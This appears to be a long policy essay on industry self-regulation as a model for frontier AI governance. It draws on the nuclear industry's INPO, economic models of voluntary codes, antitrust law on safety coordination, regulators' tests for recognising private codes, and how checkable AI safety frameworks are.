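The utilities also had a financial reason to watch one another. According to Devanney, a commentator and harsh critic of the NRC's own inspectors, the Price-Anderson Act had made the plants each other's insurers. In the game, this would raise the cost of one firm's carelessness to the other nine. The careless firm would still be tempted, but the others would have more reason to stop it. Devanney adds that INPO membership is voluntary only in theory, because a plant outside it would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

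These arrangements were tested at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's president, Zack Pate, recounted what happened in a letter that Austin (1988), an executive at the plant's operator, Philadelphia Electric, sent to the NRC in January 1988. INPO's inspectors found declining performance in December 1984 and told the chief executive. A year later they returned and gave the plant the lowest rating. Pate wrote that "standards of performance at the station are unacceptably low". Managers were defensive, but the company drew up improvement plans, and in late 1986 the rating rose to 4.

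The NRC had found much the same. Its assessment of the plant in June 1986 described sloppy work and complacency, and in November its chairman met the chief executive privately to express concern. Around the same time, Philadelphia Electric placed six engineers from General Electric on the operating shifts to make the operators more professional. The engineers told the company's managers how the operators were behaving, and when this had no effect, they told the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because of reports that operators were sleeping on shift.

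Even then INPO struggled to get results. In September 1987 it again gave Peach Bottom the lowest rating. In December the company refused to show INPO the interviews from its internal investigation, and relented only after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts. At least one interviewee described a time when everyone in the control room was asleep. Pate blamed senior management in his letter, and asked the company to send copies to the NRC's leaders, the plant's co-owners and its insurer.

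Peach Bottom supports the premise about knowledge fairly well. INPO recognised the plant's bad management more than two years before the shutdown, even though it missed the sleeping operators. The episode is much less encouraging about discipline. Years of warnings from INPO led to plans and reorganisations, but Austin conceded that the company had failed to change attitudes at the plant. Insurance didn't solve the problem either. The insurer had been entitled to INPO's evaluations since 1984, but Pate's chronology mentions no action by it before the shutdown. It took a public regulator to stop the plant. The regulator had also known about the poor management for months, and it acted when outside engineers told it something that neither its own inspectors nor INPO's had found.

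INPO may still have prevented many other problems that never became public. American plants have had no accident as serious as Three Mile Island since 1979. But the NRC also tightened its own rules after that accident, so INPO's share of the improvement can't be determined from the record. The two bodies have grown used to working together and jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) on nuclear safety. When a White House commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling in 2010, its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said it would be in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal. The nuclear example is therefore evidence for self-regulation alongside a powerful regulator, but offers little evidence about self-regulation without one.

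### What frontier AI shares with nuclear power

Both industries have few members. The NRC's undated report counts 27 members of INPO, and Thomas expects a similar body for AI to have perhaps a dozen. In a group that small, each company can watch the others closely. The companies in each industry also share a reputation, and a frightening incident has shaken each industry. INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* describes Three Mile Island as the nuclear industry's first significant wake-up call, and Holland & Knight use the same phrase for the attack on Hugging Face.

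The largest difference is competition. In 1979 most American utilities had a local monopoly, so an engineer from one could inspect another's plant without either company losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an inspector from a rival would see what that rival most wants to know. Independent inspectors reduce this problem, but they lack a peer's experience of running the same kind of system.

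AI developers also have no insurer with comparable power over them. Trout proposes one, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, that would cover a few major developers against catastrophes. He thinks one is unlikely to appear unless the government makes the insurance compulsory.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that coordinates risk management among its members, is the closest thing to INPO in AI. In April 2026 Thomas counted every major developer except xAI as a member. But he notes that membership is voluntary and that the forum has no statutory authority or government oversight. If the forum criticised a member as harshly as INPO criticised Philadelphia Electric, the member could leave and keep selling its models. A utility that ignored INPO still had to deal with the NRC, which had its own inspectors and could close the plant. American AI law does not provide for equivalent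 routine supervision.

### How the threat of law changes private rules

Even if an industry's members have good reason to cheat, the prospect of government rules may push the industry to do better. Two economic models explain how.

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models firms that clean up voluntarily to keep the public from campaigning for a law. Suppose a law would be worth $100 million to the public, but winning it would cost them $30 million in organising and lobbying. A campaign would leave the public $70 million better off, so firms can prevent one by taking voluntary measures worth somewhat more than that to the public. The firms get milder rules and avoid the cost of fighting the campaign.

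How much firms offer to do voluntarily depends on how easily the public can campaign for a law. Firms have no need to offer anything if a campaign would take more money and effort than the law is worth to the public. If a campaign would take almost none, firms may have to offer so much to prevent it that they would rather risk legislation. Voluntary measures are therefore most likely when a campaign is feasible but difficult enough that people would rather avoid it.

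Maxwell and colleagues test the idea on American factories in a 1998 working paper. Releases of seventeen toxic chemicals fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1992, although the chemicals were unregulated. Factories released less for each dollar of goods shipped in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, which the economists treat as a measure of the threat of regulation. Members of those groups may also have put pressure on factories in other ways, so the figures are consistent with the theory but don't prove it. The law had also required companies to report their releases since 1987, which made it easier for campaigners to learn who was polluting. California's disclosure rules for AI developers could similarly make it easier to organise a campaign for stricter law.

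Firms can have other political motives. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* describes how Alcoa, an aluminium company that had already cut its greenhouse gas emissions, testified for a climate law and wanted permits to be allocated in a way that rewarded past cuts. A company may adopt a rule early because it expects a law and hopes to shape it.

One objection is that the public loses a better law. If firms adopt voluntary measures to avoid the stricter rules a legislature would have imposed, it seems perverse for a regulator to reward them. Union Carbide, for example, reportedly used the chemical industry's voluntary programme, Responsible Care, as a reason to refuse stricter environmental practices.

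Maxwell and colleagues reply that the public can still campaign for a law after seeing the voluntary measures. In their model, a campaign would then win more protection with less spending on lobbying than if the firms had done nothing, because the voluntary measures give the public a better starting point. If people still decide not to campaign, they must be better off than they would have been if they had fought an industry with no voluntary measures.

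The reply is sound under the model's assumptions, but AI frameworks fit some of them badly. The model treats voluntary measures as binding, as when a factory installs cleaner machinery, but a developer can publish a strict framework while legislators are considering a bill and loosen it after the bill fails. The reply also depends on the public being able to judge what the measures achieve, which is hard when the company runs the tests. The model's benchmark is the law that lobbying would have produced, which is weaker than the best law for society. A regulator that relies on this reply should therefore make it hard for developers to withdraw their promises and ensure that the public can easily see the results.

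The other model covers what happens after an industry has set up a body to police its members. In *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005) consider a body that investigates financial agents, such as brokers, who might cheat their customers. The body chooses how often to investigate and how heavily to punish in order to maximise its members' welfare, and it investigates less often than customers would like. This is roughly because, when investigations are rare, customers have to leave brokers enough profit that they do better by being honest than by cheating. No broker can compete this profit away, because all of them work under the same weak policing.

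The threat of government enforcement makes the self-regulatory body stricter, but only as strict as it has to be. Suppose the body would prefer to investigate one broker in fifty each year, but the government would step in if it investigated fewer than one in ten. The body would then investigate one in ten, or only one in thirty if the government would tolerate that. *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, an experimental study of this model, found that the model's predictions held in carefully designed conditions. This supports the model's account of the incentives, though a laboratory can't reproduce the stakes of a real industry.

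Views differ on how closely the state needs to supervise self-regulatory bodies. Van Koten describes their overall performance as mixed and notes that, in theory, they have reasons to set lax standards or cover up violations they have found. He also cites research suggesting that in some settings the government may not need to supervise the body itself. It could still check the members directly, as the NRC did at Peach Bottom.

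An industry's own policing can even weaken other kinds of discipline. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) shows that investigations by an industry body can displace the penalty of a lost reputation and leave customers worse off. In AI, a weak seal of approval could do the same if business customers stopped asking their own questions about a model's safety.

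In both models, the quality of private rules depends on what the government or the public would do without them. An industry body that does "just enough" to keep the government away will do less if officials can't see its work or have said they won't act. So the industry's discipline also depends on the premise about what the regulator can see. A regulator that stops checking a scheme because it is working well may therefore weaken it.

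### What competition law allows

To escape the free-rider problem, firms usually have to agree on common rules and punish those that break them. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, restricts agreements between competitors that restrain trade. An agreement to delay dangerous models until safeguards are ready may be sensible, but Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat it as rivals restricting output or innovation. An industry body that punished a member by cutting it off from shared research could also look like rivals acting together against a competitor.

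Some cooperation is much safer legally. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns. The statement covered technical matters, such as the signs of an attack and defences against it, and excluded prices, output and business plans. AI developers could probably warn each other in the same way about methods of getting past safeguards. But the statement doesn't settle whether they may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases, the commitments that competition makes hardest for one developer to keep alone.

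In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours. Within about a week, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI development. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's that coordination would need a waiver and Sam Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The consumers say the slowdown could harm paying subscribers, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026). Executives'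 public support for a slower pace doesn't by itself prove that they agreed on one, but the suit shows how quickly public talk of coordination can lead to litigation.

Officials have been sceptical of an antitrust exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large developers could use the rules to keep out smaller ones. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that the law already permits legitimate safety work and that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products (both in Mondaq). Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). Lawmakers and smaller technology companies have also asked whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers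 Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

The worry about smaller rivals is reasonable, since established companies could set a testing requirement that only they can afford. But Kanter's argument leaves the free-rider problem unsolved. A company can make its product safer on its own, but it may not do so if it would lose customers to less careful rivals. The model by Maxwell and colleagues supports letting firms coordinate on voluntary limits for this reason. They found that firms acting separately would sometimes do nothing where firms acting together would have cleaned up. Their argument supports agreements to reduce harm but not agreements on prices.

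The law remains unsettled. The government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them when aicentral reviewed the matter in *The “Safety” Cartel* (2026). Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that Senators Banks and Schiff backed a bill in July with a narrow exemption for sharing information about threats, which would not cover agreements on pace. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors in November whether safety cooperation needed clearer guidance from the agencies.

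New guidance would help developers predict what the agencies will do, but it wouldn't stop private plaintiffs like the four consumers from suing. A statute could give firmer protection. Thomas notes that the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority can set common standards for rival brokers without creating antitrust liability, because Congress wrote the arrangement into law. AI developers that want to bind one another to strict release rules may therefore need the government's help to do so.

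## Tests that regulators have written for recognising private codes

Several legislatures and regulators have written conditions for recognising an industry's own rules, in fields as different as newspapers and games consoles. Six of these regimes give a fair picture of what governments ask for, how companies respond, and what happens when a scheme falls short.

### What recognition brings

Australia gives private codes the most force. Under its Online Safety Act 2021, associations that represent a section of the online industry draft codes on illegal and harmful content, and the online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, decides whether to register them. A registered code is compulsory for every company in that section, including overseas companies with Australian users. eSafety says the maximum penalty for a continuing breach is nearly A$700,000 a day.

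The American rule on children's privacy requires websites to notify parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. Under the rule's safe harbour, a website that follows the guidelines of an approved private programme counts as complying with the rule's main duties, according to eCFR's *Safe harbor programs*. The FTC can act against a member that breaks the guidelines, though it first considers the member's record in the programme.

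The European Union's ecodesign rules set environmental requirements for products, such as limits on the energy they use. Under the ecodesign regulation (European Union, 2024), manufacturers can propose their own requirements for products that the European Commission has not regulated. If the Commission accepts a proposal, it adds the proposal to an official list, and the manufacturers can expect to work under their own rules for as long as the proposal stays there.

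Codes have a weaker effect under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 40 lets associations write codes that explain how the regulation applies to their sector, and a data protection authority can approve them. A company can use its compliance with an approved code to help show that it obeys the GDPR, and authorities must consider that compliance when they set a fine. An authority can still find that a company following the code broke the law.

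The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) recognises codes for market activities that it doesn't regulate, such as immediate ("spot") trades in foreign currency. Staff at the firms it authorises must observe "proper standards of market conduct" even in these activities. Under its policy (FCA, 2018), following a recognised code "will tend to indicate" that a person has met this duty, and the FCA will usually not act against them. Some firms wanted the FCA to confirm that following a code was enough, but it refused because industry codes are sometimes vague and rarely use legal language.

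In 2012 the Leveson Inquiry, which followed a scandal over journalists hacking people's phones, recommended independent self-regulation of the British press with some official recognition. A Royal Charter of 2013 set the criteria for recognition and created the Press Recognition Panel, a body separate from ministers, to apply them. Parliament planned protection from legal costs as the main benefit for members of a recognised press regulator, but no government ever brought that provision into force.

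### What a scheme must show

The table compares the main conditions for recognition. "None" means the test does not include that condition, though a scheme may still meet it.

| Condition | US children's privacy | EU data protection | UK press | UK financial codes | EU product rules | Australian online safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of protection | Same as the public rule, or higher | Sufficient safeguards under the GDPR | Code on accuracy, privacy and journalists' conduct | Proper market conduct where no binding rule applies | Faster or cheaper progress than regulation would bring | Appropriate safeguards for the community |
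| Market coverage | None | Author must represent its sector | Open to all publishers, no minimum | Wide support, no minimum | 80% of units sold | Author must represent its sector |
| Independence | Independent assessment of members | Accredited monitor without conflicts of interest | Board with an independent majority and no serving editors | None | Inspector without conflicts of interest | Regulator enforces the code itself |
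| Monitoring | Full review of each member every year | Checks by the monitor | Complaints, and investigations of serious breaches | None, but firms monitor their own staff | Yearly compliance report | Complaints and investigations by the regulator |
| Sanctions | Public reports, redress, payments, referral to the FTC, or equally effective action | Suspension or exclusion | Corrections, and fines of up to £1 million | None | Removal after three months without sufficient correction | Injunctions and daily penalties |
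| Reporting | Yearly report to the FTC, public list of members | Monitor tells the authority about sanctions | Public annual report | Author reports changes to the code | Public progress and compliance reports | Left to each code |
| Review and withdrawal | FTC can revoke approval at any time | Authority must revoke a failing monitor's accreditation | Review after two years, then every three | Expires after three years, earlier withdrawal possible | Commission can demand a revision or delete the measure | No fixed term |

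Every regime measures private rules against some public standard, but some standards specify more in advance than others. An American programme must compare its guidelines with each provision of the children's privacy rule and show that they give children substantially the same protection or more. This comparison is possible because the rule already contains detailed duties. Australia's test of "appropriate community safeguards" leaves more to the regulator's judgement.

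The FCA recognises codes only where no binding rule applies, so it has even less to compare a code with. It instead asks whether the code reflects what knowledgeable, experienced and reasonable people in the market would consider proper. This risks letting the industry's habits define good conduct, so the FCA also rules out codes that condone practices it has objected to.

A regulator would be in a similar position under SB 53, California's law on AI frameworks. It could check a framework against the law's list of topics, but it couldn't show that the framework protects people as well as the law does, because the law specifies no level of protection.

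In five of the six regimes, all but the FCA's, somebody outside the company checks whether it follows the rules, and the company faces some consequence if it doesn't. An official review, set up after traders' misconduct in foreign exchange and in the setting of Libor, a benchmark interest rate, had found that earlier industry codes failed partly because they lacked "teeth". Some respondents to the FCA's consultation suggested that codes should need independent monitoring and enforcement, but the final criteria don't require either. The FCA relied on firms to train and monitor their own staff, and said it would not take action based solely on a breach of a code. This is a light test, but it is defensible because recognition gives firms some reassurance and no immunity.

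Regimes that require independence apply the requirement to different people. The press criteria apply it mainly to those who run the scheme, and bar serving editors from the board, while the GDPR applies it mainly to the body that monitors compliance. Under Article 41, a data protection authority must check that body's expertise and independence before accrediting it. The authority can also fine the body for failing to act against members that break the code, which few other regimes allow.

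American programmes used to be hard for outsiders to examine. BBB National Programs' *Foghorn Whistle Blows* describes how the FTC strengthened their transparency duties in a revision it began in 2019. Since the amendments took effect in 2025, each programme has had to publish a list of its members and update it every six months. Its yearly report to the FTC must name members that have left, describe each disciplinary action and include copies of complaints that members broke the guidelines. The FTC can therefore spot a programme that receives many complaints but disciplines nobody.

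Only the ecodesign rules require a minimum market share. Signatories to a measure must account for at least 80 per cent of units sold, because the private rules replace public ones and a manufacturer that doesn't sign might face neither. This condition is unnecessary under American privacy law, where a website that joins no programme is still subject to the public rule, and in Australia, where a registered code binds the whole section of the industry it covers.

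A government that relied on AI developers' voluntary rules instead of a statute would face the same problem as the Commission. But market share would be a poor measure of coverage for AI, because a developer with few customers could still release a dangerous model. The government would need to know whether the scheme covered every developer that could build one.

The ecodesign test is also unusual in requiring results. A measure needs quantified targets, with interim targets if it runs for a long time, and its signatories must publish their progress. Manufacturers must also show with evidence that their measure will improve products more quickly or cheaply than regulation would. The other five tests mostly concern the text of the rules and the arrangements for enforcing them, so a scheme could pass them without showing that it had reduced any harm.

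These requirements have become stricter. The European Union's *Directive 2009/125/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) made the criteria "indicative" and provided that the Commission "may" use them. The 2024 regulation makes their use compulsory, but it drops one heading from the older list in *Self-regulation (referred to in Article 17)*, "incentive compatibility". That is a pity, because the free-rider problem is mainly about whether members gain by complying.

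Expiry dates are rare too. FCA recognition lapses after three years unless the code's author applies again, so the industry has to make the case for continuing it. It also covers only the text as it stood on a particular date. An American programme must get the FTC's approval for any change to its guidelines. Either of the last two rules would strain the FCA or the FTC if applied to AI frameworks, because developers revise them often.

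Most of these tests are also written for schemes that cover more than one company. The ecodesign rules require at least two manufacturers, and the GDPR and Australian codes come from bodies that represent a sector. A framework that one AI developer wrote for itself would fail those tests, whatever it contained.

### Refusing a weak code

Australia's online safety regulator has been the most open about refusing private codes. In April 2022 it asked six industry associations to write codes on the worst online material, such as child sexual abuse and terrorist content, and listed the matters they had to cover. The associations submitted drafts that November, and in February 2023 the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, sent them her preliminary objections. In *DIS notification letter*, Inman Grant (2023) told the industry that she intended to write a standard herself for any section whose code she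 refused.

The associations made what eSafety called "significant amendments" and resubmitted eight codes on 31 March. Two months later Inman Grant accepted five, refused two and postponed her decision on one. Communications Alliance (2023), one of the associations, said it was very pleased that five had been accepted.

One of the refused codes covered most apps and websites, as well as file and photo storage services such as Apple's iCloud and Microsoft's OneDrive. In its *Summary of Reasons* (2023), eSafety objected that the code required high-risk websites to detect known child sexual abuse images but exempted the storage services, even though offenders use them to share such images. The associations defended the exemption by citing privacy and differences between the services. eSafety replied that widely available tools could detect the images without reviewing the contents of people's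 files. These tools compare a file's digital fingerprint with the fingerprints of images that specialist organisations have verified.

eSafety's other objection was that the code required storage services to have policies against illegal material, but didn't require a service to enforce its policy if it considered itself unable to review what users stored. eSafety worried that companies would judge their abilities by their existing systems and never redesign them. It concluded that requirements to have policies "are not effective without a requirement to apply" them. SB 53 avoids the most basic version of this problem by requiring developers to keep their promises, but a promise can still depend on the developer's own judgement of what is feasible.

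eSafety postponed the code on search engines for a different reason. Companies had begun to build generative AI into their search services while the code was being written, and the draft didn't deal with the risk that these tools would produce abuse images or extremist propaganda. Inman Grant gave the industry four weeks to revise it. She registered the new version in September 2023, and Medianet (2023) reported that it would take effect the following March. Here the threat of refusal was enough to get a better code within a few months.

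The five accepted codes took effect in December 2023, but the standards that replaced the two refused codes did not take effect until December 2024. Refusal therefore left storage and messaging services without a code or standard for about a year longer than acceptance would have. A regulator could reasonably accept that delay to get a duty to detect abuse images, though the delay would have been harder to justify if no standard had followed.

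The European Commission had a similar choice over printers, whose manufacturers had run a voluntary agreement since 2011. One revision, EuroVAprint's *Industry voluntary agreement to improve the environmental performance*, claimed to cover more than 95 per cent of units sold in the EU. In March 2022 the Commission rejected another revision and said that it would regulate instead, according to The Recycler's *Voluntary Agreement* (2022). RTM World's *EU Commission Rejects Imaging Equipment Agreement* quotes the Commission's finding that accepting the new text would not achieve the objectives. High coverage did not make up for rules that the Commission considered too weak.

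American regulators have also used the approval stage to improve a scheme. When kidSAFE applied to run a children's privacy programme, some of the public doubted it could make its members comply. Winston & Strawn's *FTC Approves Sixth COPPA Safe Harbor Program* reports that kidSAFE changed the programme to meet these and other concerns, and the FTC then approved it.

In all these cases the regulator could refuse recognition because it had an alternative. eSafety and the Commission could write their own rules, as the Commission could also have done in place of the EU's AI code. The FTC already had a rule that would apply to any website outside a programme. A regulator without an alternative has to compare a weak code with nothing, and the weak code will often look better.

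### Withdrawing recognition

In 2012 the FTC approved a company, Aristotle, to run a children's privacy programme. Early in 2021 the FTC warned Aristotle that it might not have monitored its members well enough. The FTC found Aristotle's response inadequate, and its staff said they would recommend revoking the approval. Aristotle withdrew on 1 June, before the commissioners could vote. The FTC announced the removal on 4 August, according to Bloomberg Law's *Aristotle Loses FTC Approval for Children’s Privacy Compliance* (2021). MediaPost's *Aristotle Removed From COPPA 'Safe Harbor' Program* reports that Aristotle denied intentionally departing from the standards.

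The episode suggests that the FTC's powers work fairly well, because a credible threat of revocation was enough to end the programme's approved status. Websites that had paid Aristotle lost their favourable treatment but remained under the public rule, so children's protection had no gap. Less reassuringly, Aristotle was the first approved programme to lose that status in two decades. The others may have done their work well, but Samuel Levine, the FTC's director of consumer protection, saw a "clear conflict of interest" in programmes that depend on fees from the companies they police. He promised closer scrutiny of the rest.

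The Commission seems to have been slower with set-top boxes (television decoders). Coolproducts, a campaign that favours regulation over voluntary agreements, complained that the manufacturers' agreement covered well below 80 per cent of the market and had not shown any added value. It saw no evidence that the Commission would withdraw recognition. The complaint dates from the older directive, when the criteria were only indicative. Even so, the Commission had the power to regulate these products, but a regulator also needs the time and the will to use such a power.

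Expelling a company that breaks a code can also be difficult when the industry has few members. The European Commission (2015) recognised an agreement between Microsoft, Nintendo and Sony on the energy use of games consoles because it expected quicker and cheaper results than regulation would bring. The agreement is still in force, and the latest version is 5.1, from 2025 (European Commission, *Game Consoles*). *Key points on the added value of the GCVA* (2022), by the industry body ISFE, describes a version under which a company would automatically leave the agreement if it failed to correct a breach within twelve months of the inspector's published report. But ISFE pointed out that expelling any of the three would probably take coverage below 80 per cent, and the whole agreement could then lose its recognition.

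This could make the companies careful, since one member's breach might bring regulation on all of them. It could also make everyone reluctant to find a breach, because a harsh report from the inspector might destroy the scheme and leave the Commission to write rules from scratch. A collective scheme for AI would have the same problem if it had only a dozen members and needed nearly all of them. The regulator would want penalties short of expulsion and would need a way to punish one developer without ending the scheme for the others.

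### Why firms seek recognition

British newspapers had little reason to seek recognition for their regulator. Most of the large national papers joined the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which started work in 2014 and has never applied to the Press Recognition Panel. A smaller regulator, IMPRESS, won recognition in October 2016, but its members were mostly small and local publishers, so it had no authority over the newspapers whose conduct had led to the inquiry.

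Parliament intended section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013 to give newspapers a strong incentive to join a recognised regulator. A newspaper that had not joined one would usually have had to pay both sides' legal costs in a libel case, even if it won, provided that the regulator's arbitration service could have settled the dispute. If each side had spent £200,000, the newspaper would have paid £400,000, whereas normally the losing claimant would pay most of the newspaper's costs. Members of a recognised regulator would have had protection from the claimant's costs. Ministers never brought section 40 into force, and Parliament repealed it in the Media Act 2024.

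IPSO might not have applied even if section 40 had taken effect. Many newspapers objected on principle to any official role in approving their regulator, and they considered it unjust to charge a publisher for a case it had won. They might have gone to court or accepted the higher costs. The case does show that demanding criteria achieve little when nobody important applies. The press criteria are among the strictest of the six on independence and sanctions, but most large newspapers have never had to meet them.

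The Lending Standards Board lost its members for a related reason. It checked whether British banks met voluntary standards for lending to small businesses, much of which the FCA doesn't regulate. The FCA recognised the standards in 2023, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA extends recognition of FX Global Code, UK Money Markets Code* (2025). In its most recent review, the board found 102 areas where lenders fell short, an average of 6.4 per firm. Nearly a third concerned customers in financial difficulty.

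The largest banks then left. Santander told customers it would stop taking part on 4 July 2024 (*Lending Standards Board withdrawal*, 2024), and Ulster Bank gave 1 April 2025 as its leaving date (*LSB Partnership*). Both said their treatment of customers would not change. Without the big banks, smaller lenders found membership harder to justify, and the board closed on 31 October 2025.

The Lending Standards Board's *Mind the Gap* (2025) blames the banks for using the Consumer Duty as an excuse to leave. This FCA rule, in force since 2023, sets higher standards for how firms treat retail customers, but the board says the rule was never meant to cover small-business lending. The board also cites economic pressure and a political mood favouring deregulation. It had an interest in presenting its closure as a loss to the public, so its account needs some caution, but nobody disputes that the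 banks were free to leave and did so.

The design of FCA recognition probably made it easier for banks to leave the board. A firm gets the legal benefit by following a recognised code, whether or not it has signed up, and a recognised code must be free for anyone to use. A bank could therefore leave the board, keep following the published standards, and still tell the FCA that its staff were behaving properly. Membership added a fee and inspections, which found 6.4 faults per firm. Banks would have had more reason to stay if the FCA had given the benefit only to lenders that accepted the board's inspections.

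The board had commissioned a survey in which most small businesses said they would be more likely to choose a registered lender. If they had actually chosen that way, the banks would have lost customers by leaving. The banks evidently didn't expect to lose enough to matter. Businesses that say they value registration may not look for it when they need a loan. Similarly, a business that asks whether an AI developer follows a recognised code may still buy the cheapest model.

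After the closure, the FCA removed the lending standards from its list. Its *Recognised industry codes* still lists three codes, covering foreign exchange, money markets and precious metals, each recognised until November 2028. They have kept their recognition under a light test partly because they require little of the firms that use them. The FCA received eleven responses on recognising the first two, all from firms, banks and trade bodies, and all in favour.

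The foreign exchange code has wide support, with over 1,300 statements of commitment, according to The Full FX's *UK Regulator Renews Recognition of FX Global Code*. A Bank of England official still hoped for more participation from hedge funds. Signing a statement costs much less than undergoing a yearly inspection, so the number of signatures is weak evidence about how traders behave.

The GDPR took effect in May 2018, but authorities did not approve the first two EU-wide codes until 2021, and both were for cloud computing services. Having to set up an accredited monitor may have discouraged other industries. Cloud companies have a particular reason to adopt a code, because their business customers must choose suppliers that offer sufficient guarantees on data protection, and an approved code helps to provide them. In other sectors, the chance of a somewhat smaller fine may not justify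 being monitored.

AI developers face the same calculation. SB 53 doesn't depend on it, because publication is compulsory. If a state made approval voluntary, it would need to offer a benefit that developers could get only by accepting the checks. OpenAI's 2025 equivalence proposal had the opposite fault to the press regime, because it offered a large reward for light conditions. A legislature that doesn't want to bargain could follow Australia, where companies must obey a registered code whether or not they wanted one.

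## Whether the rules can be checked and how easily they can be weakened

A company can join a scheme, willingly or because the law requires it, and still promise almost nothing. Before a regulator gives a promise legal weight, the text should meet two conditions. An outsider with access to the company's records must be able to tell whether the company kept the promise. The company must also be unable to weaken the promise once keeping it would require a sacrifice, such as delaying a release.

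A promise can be hard to weaken without being easy to check, and vice versa. "We will never release an unsafe model" could stay in a framework for decades without anyone proving a breach. "We will test our models every three months" is easy to check, but that helps little if the company can change three months to six when it falls behind.

### Writing a checkable promise

OpenAI's promise not to release a High model until the risks are "sufficiently minimized" sounds firm, but the company decides what is sufficient. If it releases a model, it presumably thinks the risks are low enough, and an outsider who disagrees can't easily show a breach. For a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, a checkable version might read:

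> Before release, two outside teams will each spend at least twenty working days trying to get past the safeguards. If either team obtains usable instructions for making an agent on the attached list, we will not release the model until we have changed the safeguards and a new team has tried for twenty days and failed. At least fourteen days before release, we will publish the teams' names, the dates of their work and their conclusions.

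An inspector could check this promise against contracts, dates and reports. Somebody would still have to judge whether the instructions were usable, but an independent biologist could do that. The developer in the earlier example, which gave two experts two days, would clearly have broken the promise.

Precision has drawbacks. Twenty days may be far too short for a later model, and a company could hire teams that it expects to fail. Rule-writers may also be tempted to be precise only about things that are easy to count. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as asking it to reason step by step. Anyone could have caught the delay by checking the dates, but it hardly mattered. The weak tests could have made a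 model look safer than it was, and only a specialist with access to them would have noticed. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in both cases, and it extended the deadline to six months to avoid rushed work.

Some thresholds are hard to check even for the company that wrote them. In announcing the latest major revision of its safety framework, Anthropic (2026) explains that its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But the tests aren't enough to show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

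A developer can avoid part of this problem by tying its safeguards to test scores instead of the danger itself. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model, reports no definitive evidence that the model had reached High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI applied the High safeguards against cyberattacks anyway, because the model had passed OpenAI's thresholds on three benchmarks. An outsider can check whether a score passed a threshold much more easily than whether a model could cause severe harm.

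### Ratings of frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI (2025) measured how much the twelve published frameworks commit their companies to do. They scored each company from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 criteria, which are adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight. A framework that doesn't mention a topic gets 0, one that partly addresses it gets 25, and one that covers it in substantial detail gets 75. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others reviewed all 780 scores.

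Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, and OpenAI came second with 33. Cohere came last with 8, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best provision any competitor had adopted on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

| Group of criteria | Highest score | Median | All the best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | OpenAI, 32% | 16% | 47% |
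| Analysing risks and setting limits | OpenAI, 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Safeguards | Anthropic, 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | Anthropic, 49% | 20% | 75% |

A company can't easily claim that stronger promises on governance are impractical, because a competitor has often made them already. G42, for example, promises annual external audits of its compliance, and OpenAI's board can reverse management's decisions. Setting limits on risk may be harder, since all twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept in terms that an outsider could verify. All twelve also scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

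The scores measure only what the documents say, so a careful company with a short framework scores badly, while one that ignores its detailed promises scores well. xAI, for instance, had committed to share evaluation results but released its model Grok 4 without the usual document containing them. The method also gives credit for weak promises, so a company could earn a good score for defining a threshold that is too high to catch anything dangerous.

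Other problems are smaller. Researchers can disagree about whether a passage addresses a topic "partially" or "moderately", though SaferAI published its reasoning for every score. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third, as the study discloses. The benchmark is deliberately aspirational, so a low score doesn't show that a company is reckless.

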